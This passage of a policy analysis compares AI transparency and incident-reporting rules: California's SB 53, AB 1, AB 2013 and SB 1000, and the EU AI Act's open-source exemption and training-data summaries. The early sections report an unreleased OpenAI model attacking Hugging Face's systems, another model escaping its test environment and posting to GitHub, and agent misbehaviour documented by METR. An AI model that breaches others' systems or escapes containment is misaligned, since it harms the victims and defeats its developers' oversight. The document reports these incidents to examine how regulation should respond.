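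It remains legally unsettled whether the attack was reportable. The Office of Emergency Services has given its view, but in December *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's summary of a bill to strengthen SB 53, still called the question "unclear". Bauer-Kahan chairs the Assembly committee that analysed SB 53 before it passed.

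The draft of SB 53 that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered in July 2025 might have covered the attack more clearly, because it counted some property damage as well as injuries. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, late amendments added the requirement for "death or bodily injury". Hugging Face had to rebuild compromised machines, replace credentials and bring in forensic specialists. Lawyers could have disputed whether those costs were property damage, but the earlier draft would not have required an injury.

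### What OpenAI volunteered

Even if the attack was reportable, SB 53 would have required OpenAI to disclose much less than it did. The text published by Counsel Stack, a legal database, gives a developer 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state, or 24 hours to alert an authority if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. If OpenAI discovered the attack on 16 July, it had until 31 July to report it, and it went public on 21 July.

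A report to the state would also have been confidential. Arnold and Llerena say it would have needed little more than the date and a brief summary. SB 53 does not require a developer to tell the victim, so OpenAI could have complied fully with the law while Hugging Face still did not know who had attacked it.

OpenAI therefore appears to have made its public statements, published its technical report and given investigators access voluntarily. KQED, citing Bloomberg, quotes a spokesperson as saying that OpenAI also talked to law enforcement and other authorities. The voluntary disclosures gave the public far more information than the law would have, but OpenAI decided when to speak and what investigators could examine.

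Another problem with voluntary reporting, Arnold and Llerena point out, is that companies that disclose incidents attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. Anthropic and Meta reported similar incidents soon after OpenAI did, but other developers' silence does not show that they have had none. METR had already documented dozens of cases of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. METR wants companies to log such cases systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' investigations.

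Arnold and Llerena would require reports whenever an incident reveals a failure of a model's safeguards or something unexpected about its dangerous abilities, even if nobody has been hurt. Under SB 53, a company may have to determine whether its model was deceptive and whether catastrophic risk has increased before it knows whether it must report. Often only an investigation can answer those questions, and the report is supposed to help officials decide whether to investigate. Arnold and Llerena suggest keeping most reports brief and allowing more time for the details, so that staff can deal with the incident first.

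### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to incidents involving models still in training or evaluation. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) describes the company as the first major AI developer to request changes to the law. OpenAI had not registered a position on SB 53 with the Assembly committee in 2025, though it had openly opposed SB 1047.

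OpenAI wanted developers to monitor these models for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but it might not cover a model that escaped onto the internet without threatening anyone else's data. The day before OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack, it disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code.

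Focusing on unreleased models also misses part of the problem, because SB 53's reporting requirement already covers all of a developer's frontier models, released or not. The attack probably did not have to be reported because nobody was injured and the law defines deception so narrowly.

State officials meanwhile looked for other ways to get information. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that 15 states were jointly demanding answers. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and sued OpenAI in November. The California Department of Justice's *Consumer Protection* (2026) lists two claims, both of which OpenAI can dispute: that the company created a public nuisance by endangering the public, and that it broke the state's law against unfair business practices, partly through misleading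 statements.

A lawsuit could force OpenAI to hand over internal records about matters the outside investigators agreed not to examine. But suing is a slow way to learn about an incident, and it may make other companies more reluctant to volunteer information that a state could use against them.

### AB 1 and open-weight developers

Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1 on 7 December 2026. The bill would expand the definition of a critical safety incident to include that summer's losses of control. Developers would have to report an incident to the government within 24 hours, or to an authority within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. They would also have to assess frontier models for catastrophic risk before using them internally or releasing them.

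Large developers would have to accept embedded evaluators assigned by the state to provide independent oversight. Evaluators already inside OpenAI might have learned of the irregular activity in May. Even if they had not, the state would not have had to wait for the company to invite investigators and agree terms with them. Bauer-Kahan's bill would also let the Office of Emergency Services issue emergency orders to contain an incident or to make a company disclose information about it.

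AB 1 would cover many more models than SB 53 does. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *RTFB* that AB 1 lowers the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations. Mowshowitz strongly supports the bill but expects legislators to fix some technical problems.

The new threshold would cover some open-weight models that SB 53 leaves out. Meta's largest Llama model in mid-2024 took nearly four times the threshold amount of computation, so the bill would cover a new model trained on that scale. Many well-known open models would still fall below the threshold. The usual rough estimate, based on the number of weights and training tokens, puts DeepSeek-R1's base model at about a third of the threshold, the 32-billion-weight version of Qwen3 at about 7 × 10^24 operations, and the largest Olmo 3 model at only about 10^24. But a developer that trained a successor to that Qwen3 model with 50 per cent more computation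 would cross the threshold.

AB 1 would also change which companies count as large, replacing SB 53's revenue test with a threshold of more than $100 million in annual spending on frontier AI research and development. A well-funded start-up that gives away a very powerful model before earning much revenue avoids SB 53's fuller duties, but it would probably count as large under AB 1, and the state would then assign it an evaluator.

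Bauer-Kahan's summary does not mention open weights, and the duties it describes apply whether or not a developer publishes a model's weights. But a risk assessment before release would matter more for an open-weight model, and an emergency order would be less effective. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted its prototype after the attack, but a developer that had already published the weights could secure only its own copies.

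## The EU AI Act: open release accepted in place of documentation

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, exempts many open-weight developers from some of its documentation requirements, on the theory that an open model is already transparent. California's SB 53 imposes the same duties on developers whether or not they publish their weights.

The main provision, *Article 53* (European Commission), places four duties on anyone who develops a general-purpose model and offers it in the EU. The developer must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, including the test results, and show it to the EU's AI Office or national regulators on request. It must also give documentation to companies that build the model into their own products, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content it used for training.

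A developer does not have to provide either kind of documentation if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, the architecture and information on the model's use. If the developer is based outside the EU, Article 54 also exempts it from appointing a legal representative there. It must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary.

The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Under Article 55, developers of these models, open or closed, must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

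These rules have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), a set of amendments called the AI Omnibus has since postponed other parts of the Act, including the rules for some high-risk systems, which now start in December 2027. The official text shows no changes to Article 53.

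### What the EU counts as open source

The European Commission explained the exemption in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines do not bind developers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, or requires companies with very many users to get further permission. The Llama 2 licence is ruled out by the last of these restrictions.

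Charging for the model also ends the exemption. A developer loses it by charging businesses while letting academics use the model free, or by offering the model only on a website that charges fees or shows advertisements. Requiring users' personal data counts as charging unless the developer needs the data only for security. But the developer may sell optional support or a premium version alongside the free model, so a large company can give away its weights and still make money from them.

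This standard is looser than the Open Source AI Definition. The Commission does not ask for the training code or a detailed description of the data. Unlike the Open Source Initiative, it accepts licence terms that forbid dangerous uses, if those terms are proportionate to the risk and do not unfairly target particular groups. Many models that the Initiative would call merely open-weight can therefore count as open source in the EU.

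The guidelines also address who is responsible for a modified copy of a model, a question that caused a lot of trouble for SB 1047. Somebody who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. Those duties then cover only the modification, unless the original model had systemic risk. The European Commission thinks few modifications are that large today. For the largest models, it accepts that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such a big modification will change the risk, which is close to what open-source groups told California in 2024.

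### Three models under the rules

The largest Olmo 3 model took about 10^24 operations to train. That is above 10^23, the level at which the Commission usually treats a language model as general-purpose, and well below the level for systemic risk. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the weights and much more under a permissive licence, so Olmo 3 should qualify for the exemption if the Act covers it at all, since some models developed for research fall outside the rules.

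If the institute had released the same model under the Llama 2 licence, it would have to provide all the documentation, even though outsiders could download exactly the same files. A third developer might use Olmo's permissive licence for a model as large as Meta's largest Llama model of mid-2024, which was well above the threshold for systemic risk.

| Duty | Olmo 3 | Olmo 3 with the Llama 2 licence | Very large model with a permissive licence |
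|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Excused | Required | Required |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Excused | Required | Required |
| Legal representative, if based outside the EU | Excused | Required | Required |
| Copyright policy | Required | Required | Required |
| Public summary of training content | Required | Required | Required |
| Risk assessment, incident reports and security | Not required | Not required | Required |

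DeepSeek-R1 probably falls in the same category as Olmo 3. It has a permissive licence, and its base model fell well below the threshold for systemic risk, so DeepSeek would not have to prepare test results for the AI Office. The Commission can designate a smaller model as having systemic risk, but it must decide this case by case.

### What the weights leave out

The Act's preamble gives two reasons for the exemption. Open models can contribute to research, innovation and economic growth, and they "should be considered to ensure high levels of transparency and openness" if their developers publish the weights and information about architecture and use.

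The second reason is only partly convincing. Annex XI of the Act lists what the technical documentation must contain. According to *Obligations on GPAI providers*, a guide by the law firm Taylor Wessing, this includes the model's intended tasks, architecture and number of parameters. The annex also requires the main design choices and the reasons for them, where the training data came from and how the developer filtered it, the computing power used, and the energy consumed. Article 53 adds the testing process and results.

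Anyone with the weights can see the architecture, count the parameters and test what the model does. But they can't tell from the weights what the developer's own tests found, why it chose one design over another, which documents it filtered out or how much energy it used.

The Act still requires a copyright policy and a summary of training content for open models because, according to its preamble, an open release does not necessarily reveal much about the training data. An open release may also reveal little about the developer's own testing, but outsiders can run new tests on an open model, whereas they cannot reconstruct its training data.

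The public loses little when open release replaces documentation, because it would never have seen the excused documents. Some would have gone to regulators, who must keep them confidential, and the rest to companies that build on the model. Those companies still get some information, because a developer must publish at least the model's capabilities and limitations, the types of input and output it handles, and the technical means needed to build it into a product to qualify for the exemption. The AI Office loses the most, because it can still request information from an exempt developer, but the developer may never have written that information down.

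The better defence of the exemption is that the paperwork would burden volunteer projects, which have no compliance department and may earn nothing from their models. Finding a legal representative in the EU would be especially troublesome for a small group based elsewhere. If these requirements led a project to block European users, Europeans would lose a useful model and the AI Office would still have no documentation.

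But the exemption depends on the licence and the model, not the developer's resources. Alibaba would probably qualify with its 32-billion-weight Qwen3 model, while a ten-person start-up with a closed model of the same size would not. If cost were the only concern, an exemption for small developers would make more sense.

### Who reads the safety reports

Developers of the largest models can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under the safety and security chapter, a developer gives the AI Office a safety framework and a detailed report on each model, normally before release. The developer has to publish only summaries of these documents, and only where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. The developer can remove details that would weaken its safeguards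 or expose commercial secrets.

SB 53 guarantees the public more than this, because it requires large developers in California to publish their frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments. But the AI Office can get much more than California's officials can. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand documents and order a developer to reduce a risk.

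Safety advocates have good reason to accept some secrecy in return for a regulator with these powers. A full report to the AI Office can describe a weakness that nobody should publish, and officials can test the model themselves instead of trusting the developer's results. But groups that grade companies or test models, such as the Future of Life Institute and METR, have only the published summaries to compare with their own findings. They also must trust the AI Office to notice an inadequate report.

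Open-source advocates get even less from a confidential report, but these duties don't apply to small open projects. The confidentiality matters more to a company that fine-tunes a very large open model, which would benefit from knowing exactly which dangers the original developer found. According to Özcan and colleagues, the code recognises that developers can't easily monitor open models after release, and encourages them to concentrate on safeguards before release and on telling downstream users about the risks.

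The Commission can also order a developer to recall a model from the market, but the recall would not affect copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

Meta refused to sign the code, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* (2025). Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Companies that don't sign still have to obey the Act and can expect more requests for information.

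The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was an early test of confidential reporting. The Commission's definition of a serious incident is broader than California's. It includes serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, even if nobody is hurt, such as a model copying its own weights to another computer. Yet Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the attack from a company's blog post, according to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026). The Commission could not fine anyone at the time. It has since opened complaint channels for the public and for companies that build on other developers' models, and a confidential one for whistleblowers.

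### The public summary of training data

The training summary is the only document that every developer of a general-purpose model, open or closed, must publish. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out a three-part form for this summary, covering general information about the model and its data, the sources of the data, and how the developer handled copyright and illegal content.

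The amount of detail required depends on where the data came from. A developer must name and link to each public dataset that makes up more than 3 per cent of the public data of its type. For web pages it collected itself, it must list the top 10 per cent of sites by the amount of material they supplied. Small and medium-sized companies only have to list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 sites, whichever is lower. For material licensed from rights holders, a developer only has to say that it has such licences and what type of content they cover, such as text or images.

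The form requires only rough quantities. A developer can report the amount of text by ticking one of three boxes: under a billion tokens, between a billion and ten trillion, or over ten trillion. The top of the middle range is 10,000 times the bottom. The developer also doesn't have to reveal how it mixed its sources, so nobody could rebuild a model from the summary. The summary would not satisfy the Open Source AI Definition either.

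Some of the questions are useful to both safety advocates and open-source developers. One is how the developer removed illegal material such as child sexual abuse images, which outsiders found in LAION-5B. Another is which commercially available models the developer used to generate training data. A truthful answer from DeepSeek would have helped settle whether it had deliberately trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models, though the answer would not have covered AI-written pages that DeepSeek happened to collect from the web.

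The form includes no question about whether the developer filtered out legal but hazardous text, such as papers that could help someone make a biological weapon. Safety advocates probably want to know this more than anything else about an open-weight model's training data, because filtering is one of the few safeguards that can survive fine-tuning.

Few developers had published a summary by early 2026. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes a January search that found only four, plus a similar document from Microsoft, and none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Models released before August 2025 don't need a summary until August 2027, but many of the big companies had released newer models by the time of the search. The search also took place before the Commission could fine anyone, so it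 does not show how companies behaved once enforcement began.

The researchers graded each document against up to 242 questions about whether it was complete, clear and easy to use.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss National AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | B+ | A |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash, an open collaboration | B+ | C+ |
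| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

Blankvoort and colleagues were not sure Microsoft meant its document as the official summary. Microsoft had replied to a question about its use of public data by saying that it follows the laws on personal information. The grades also measure how well a developer filled in the form, not how much the developer revealed. Bria did well partly because it used only licensed data, for which the form requires very little information.

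Even so, Hugging Face, the Swiss initiative and SpeakLeash completed the summary when far richer companies had not. This weakens the argument that small open projects can't cope with paperwork, although the summary is much shorter than the documentation they are excused from writing.

### Why copyright holders want the same information

Authors and publishers want to know about training data because they can't easily enforce their rights without knowing whether a company used their work.

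The Hungarian publisher Like Company ran into this problem when it sued Google over the Gemini chatbot. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) advised the EU's Court of Justice on 3 November that the questions about training were inadmissible, partly because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. The questions about how the chatbot uses articles when it answers users could go ahead.

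A training summary might have helped, but only if the publisher's site was among the biggest sources. The Commission recommends that developers tell rights holders on request whether they used material from a smaller site, but does not require it. The AI Office also will not check whether a developer used a particular work.

A California bill, AB 412, would go further by requiring developers to identify the copyrighted works they trained on. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed it in a June 2026 Techdirt article. It argued that developers could not comply, because the US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of protected works and copyright information on the web is often missing or wrong. It also expected the bill to entrench the largest companies. Open-source developers could have the most trouble with such a rule, so their alliance with copyright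 holders has limits.

### California's AB 2013

California already has a more modest law on training data. AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems available in the state to publish what *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) calls "high-level summaries" of the data. Unlike SB 53, it has no threshold for computation or revenue, and it does not exempt open models.

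| Subject | EU summary | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must publish | Developers of general-purpose models | Developers of generative AI systems offered to Californians |
| People who fine-tune a model | Usually only if they use over a third of the original computation | Covered if they materially change how the system works |
| Sources | Names of large public datasets and of the most-used websites | Sources or owners of the datasets |
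| Copyright | How the developer respects requests not to use material | Whether the data includes protected works, and whether the developer bought or licensed data |
| Personal information | Whether the developer used data from its own users | Whether the data includes personal information |
| AI-generated data | Names of the commercial models that produced it | Whether the developer used any |
| Maximum fine | 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None specified in the law |

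AB 2013 covers more people than the EU rules but requires less precision. A hobbyist who fine-tunes an open model and offers it to Californians may have to publish a summary under AB 2013 but would rarely have to in the EU. But under AB 2013 a company could describe its sources so broadly that a publisher would learn almost nothing, whereas the EU's list of websites at least contains names.

The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group that supports the law, wrote in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply. xAI instead sued California's attorney general in December 2025, arguing that training datasets are trade secrets and "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). xAI also argued that the law violates its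 freedom of speech by forcing it to publish. The company had scored zero for training data in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index.

On 4 March 2026, federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, 2026). He found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, but he did not make a final ruling on whether the law is constitutional. xAI appealed in May, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026). California replied that the law regulates only commercial speech because it gives consumers facts they can use to choose between products.

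The appeal brought together people with different reasons for wanting the data. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, joined by 28 scholars and civil society groups, asked the court to uphold the law, according to S.T.O.P.'s *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026). The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, argued in a separate brief that the public needs to know more about how companies build these systems (*xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). Safety advocates have a further interest in the outcome because, if the courts accept xAI's free-speech argument, companies could try it against SB 53, which also makes them publish information they might prefer to keep private.

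## SB 1000: labels on AI content and licences that cannot be revoked

California's AI Transparency Act uses "transparency" in a third sense. It requires developers to label the images, video and audio that their AI systems make, so that people can find out where they came from. The label identifies the system but doesn't disclose its weights, training data or safety tests.

The Act's backers are mainly worried about deception, not catastrophic risk. In *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), Senator Josh Becker, who wrote the Act, mentions faked recordings of election candidates and scammers who clone the voices of their victims' relatives. In *California Governor signs key artificial intelligence transparency bill into law*, supporters at Consumer Reports also point to scams and misinformation. But the Act raises a problem that SB 53 largely avoids, which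 is how to enforce a disclosure duty after a developer has given its model away.

Governor Newsom signed the original bill, SB 942, on 19 September 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *Newsom signs AI watermark, affordable housing bills* (2024). In October 2025, a second law, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025), delayed SB 942 until 2 August 2026 and added duties for large online platforms, camera makers and sites that host AI models.

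Becker's SB 1000 then rewrote much of the Act. The Assembly passed the final text 72 to 0 and the Senate 40 to 0, according to CalMatters' legislative record (2026). Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it took effect immediately. Earlier drafts would have required developers to withdraw a user's licence if they learned that the user had disabled the labels. Open-source groups disagreed about whether this requirement was compatible with their licences, and the legislature made withdrawal optional in August.

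### What the labels contain

The Act requires a "latent disclosure", a label that people can't see but software can read. The label must record the developer's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. It must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with". The developer has to provide a free tool for reading the labels, or direct users to someone else's. AI-written text doesn't need a label.

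Current labels are fragile. *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026), a staff analysis from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, notes that screenshots, file compression and photo editors can remove a watermark, a marker hidden in the content. People can also discredit a genuine photograph by having an AI system return the same picture with an AI label. WITNESS (2026), an organisation that helps people record and verify video evidence, adds that the most common labelling technology ties each label to the exact contents of a file, so cropping the picture breaks the link.

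The 2024 law also required developers to offer users a visible label, but SB 1000 removed this requirement. Becker argued that visible labels encourage people to assume that anything unlabelled is real. ForensicVB, a company that supported the bill, said that some abusers reportedly mark real images of child sexual abuse as AI-generated, hoping investigators will look elsewhere. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy objected to the change because visible labels are the easiest for ordinary people to notice. Becker's argument also applies to hidden labels once people get used to checking for them.

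Disability Rights California warned that labelling AI-generated voices could disclose the disabilities of people who speak through them, such as some people with motor neurone disease. The legislature gave systems designed mainly as assistive technology an exemption until 2029.

### Small developers lose their exemption

Until SB 1000, the labelling rules covered only systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users. They now cover anyone who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026).

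Becker justified the change by saying that labels cost little compared with developing a model. That is true for a company that trains an image generator from scratch, but less true for a hobbyist who fine-tunes someone else's and posts the result. The hobbyist would probably count as producing a system.

The penalty is $5,000 per violation. For developers, each day counts as a separate violation, so a month without labels could cost $150,000. SB 53 sets no fine for small developers, even though it covers far more powerful models.

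### Why open licences were a problem

A company that runs an image generator on its own servers can add a label to every picture, and its users can't switch the labelling off. If the company publishes the weights, users can run the generator themselves. The labelling step is often a separate piece of code that they can delete, and fine-tuning may remove a watermark trained into the weights.

The 2024 law tried to prevent this through contracts. A developer had to require its licensees to keep the system's ability to add labels, and had to revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee had removed it. This could work for a company with a few business customers. But open-source licences are "perpetual and irrevocable" by design, as GitHub, which Microsoft owns, put it. People build on open-source software because they know its owner can't later withdraw the licence. A developer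 that had released a model under such a licence would be unable to revoke it when the Act required.

SB 1047's original shutdown duty caused a similar difficulty, since it also assumed that developers could control copies they had given away.

Becker's first draft of SB 1000 would have shortened the deadline for revoking a licence to 48 hours. On 9 June 2026 he amended the bill in ways that helped open developers. The deadline became 72 hours, and the duty to revoke applied only if the developer knew that an "identifiable" licensee had altered the system. The amended bill also stated that developers did not have to monitor or investigate what licensees did, so a developer could publish its weights without having to search the internet for altered copies.

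The June text also required labels only "to the extent it is technically feasible", and the final law keeps this wording. The wording matters especially for open models, because a label can hardly be "extraordinarily difficult to remove" if the user controls the software that adds it. A court might excuse open developers from making their labels durable, or it might decide they should have used a stronger method.

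But other parts of the June amendments worsened the conflict with open licences. Developers would have had to write a right of termination into their licences. A licensee who lost permission would have had to stop using and distributing the system, including any modified versions.

### Open-source groups disagree

Later that month, GitHub joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-generator company Black Forest Labs in asking for changes. The coalition said the termination rule would create uncertainty for everyone who builds on open models. It also considered the rule unnecessary, because the Act already applied directly to developers who modify and deploy AI systems.

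The coalition proposed that developers should only have to notify downstream users. It took this idea from the European Union's code of practice on labelling AI content, which is separate from the EU's code for general-purpose models. According to GitHub, the labelling code accepts documentation that tells downstream users about best practices. The EU's labelling rules have much the same purpose as California's Act, and the chairs of the group that drafted them said in Becker's August press release that the Act had played "an instrumental role" in their work.

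Bradley Kühn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, who had also opposed the Open Source AI Definition, thought the coalition was misleading legislators. In *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, Kühn (2026) called the Act good policy on balance and argued that the companies disliked it because it made them do more for their users. However, the coalition had asked for amendments rather than the bill's defeat, and the official analyses list no opponents.

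Kühn's legal argument began by claiming that the dispute was moot, because no widely used generative AI system is open source. GitHub's announcement named no model that the law would affect. But the licensing problem doesn't depend on whether a model meets Kühn's strict standard for open source. If a company released an image generator as DeepSeek released R1, with an MIT licence and no training data, Kühn would not call it open source, but the company still couldn't revoke the licence.

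Kühn agreed that permissive licences such as MIT are irrevocable, but pointed out that they allow a distributor to add terms. A company could therefore release a model under the MIT licence with an extra condition about labels. This would work for new releases but not for copies that people already have under the plain MIT licence. Many open-source developers would also object because the condition would restrict how people may modify the model.

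Kühn had a different answer for the GNU General Public License (GPL), which requires people who distribute modified software to share it on the same terms. The GPL ends automatically for anyone who breaks its terms, so termination is not new in open source. It also requires people who can't meet both its terms and their other legal obligations to stop distributing the software. But removing a label does not in itself break the GPL, which allows modifications. According to Kühn, a conflict with California's law could still force everyone in the distribution chain to stop sharing the model. The licence would have worked as written, but developers who relied on the model would face the uncertainty that the coalition wanted to avoid.

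The Software Freedom Conservancy also wrote a letter for supporters to send to their senators. Its *California AI Transparency Act amendment under consideration in SB 1000* (2026) said that the bill had "no fatal flaws" for open source.

WITNESS found the Conservancy's analysis persuasive. In a letter to Becker on 17 August, it asked the legislature to keep the termination rule because labels often disappear after a system or a piece of content leaves the original developer's control. WITNESS called termination the only available way to stop a licensee from running an unlabelled system indefinitely. It also worried that the public would learn to ignore labels if only some AI content had them.

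This was a good reason to impose consequences on licensees, but the developer didn't have to be the one imposing them. TechNet, a trade group, had told the Assembly committee in June that the bill made developers police their customers, and asked for duties that applied directly to licensees.

### The August compromise

Four days after WITNESS wrote its letter, the legislature changed the termination rule. The Assembly's floor analysis calls the new version a "notice-and-cure" provision that takes account of "common digital licensing practices".

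| Subject | 2024 law | SB 1000 after the June amendments | SB 1000 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those with over a million monthly users | Anyone with a publicly accessible system | Anyone with a publicly accessible system |
| What the developer must do when it grants a licence | Require the licensee to keep the labelling ability | Require compliance and reserve the right to terminate | Tell the licensee about its legal duties |
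| What the developer must do if it learns of a violation | Revoke the licence within 96 hours | Terminate permission within 72 hours | Terminate permission or send a notice within 72 hours |
| What the licensee must do | Stop using the system after losing the licence | Stop using and distributing the system after losing permission | Fix the system or stop within 96 hours of a notice, and report back |

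Suppose a small company publishes an image generator under an open licence, then sees that a university laboratory has posted a copy that adds no labels. The company has 72 hours to tell the laboratory that it is breaking the law. The laboratory then has 96 hours to restore the labels or stop using and sharing the system, and to report which it has done. If it does neither or sends no report, the company must inform the state's attorney general, but the licence remains in force throughout.

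The coalition got most of what it wanted, though the final law is stricter than its proposal. The law requires individual notices and reports to the attorney general as well as general information for licensees. It omits the mandatory termination that WITNESS wanted, but licensees still face consequences, which the August amendments may have increased. The amendments deleted a clause that let officials seek a court order and legal fees from a licensee who kept using a system after losing the licence. A licensee who ignores a notice now seems to face the ordinary penalty of $5,000 per violation.

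Neither version would do much to stop a determined scammer. The developer is unlikely to find out about someone who downloads an image generator, removes the labelling and uses it privately, and that person would probably ignore a notice or the loss of a licence. The rules are more useful against people who openly publish altered models, because these people are easier to identify and have more reason to comply.

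### Hosting sites from January 2027

AB 853 adds another limit on the spread of unlabelled systems. From 1 January 2027, as TechInformed reports, sites that host generative AI models must not knowingly offer a system that fails to add the required labels. The Act defines a hosting site as one where Californians can download a system's source code or weights, whether or not they pay. It sets no minimum size, so it covers small sites as well as Hugging Face and GitHub.

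SB 1000 did not amend this rule, but it removed the million-user threshold, which greatly increased the number of models that need labels. Hosting sites don't have to test every upload, because the ban applies only to systems they know to be non-compliant. If the company in the example also told Hugging Face about the laboratory's altered copy, Hugging Face would probably have to take it down.

A site can remove a model without revoking anyone's licence, so this rule avoids the conflict over irrevocable licences. Removal also stops new downloads from that site, though not the use of existing copies. But a cautious site might require everyone who uploads an image generator to prove that it adds labels, or might block Californians from downloading models it hasn't checked. Either policy would be hardest on volunteers who share small, modified models, most of whom had no duties under the Act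 before SB 1000.
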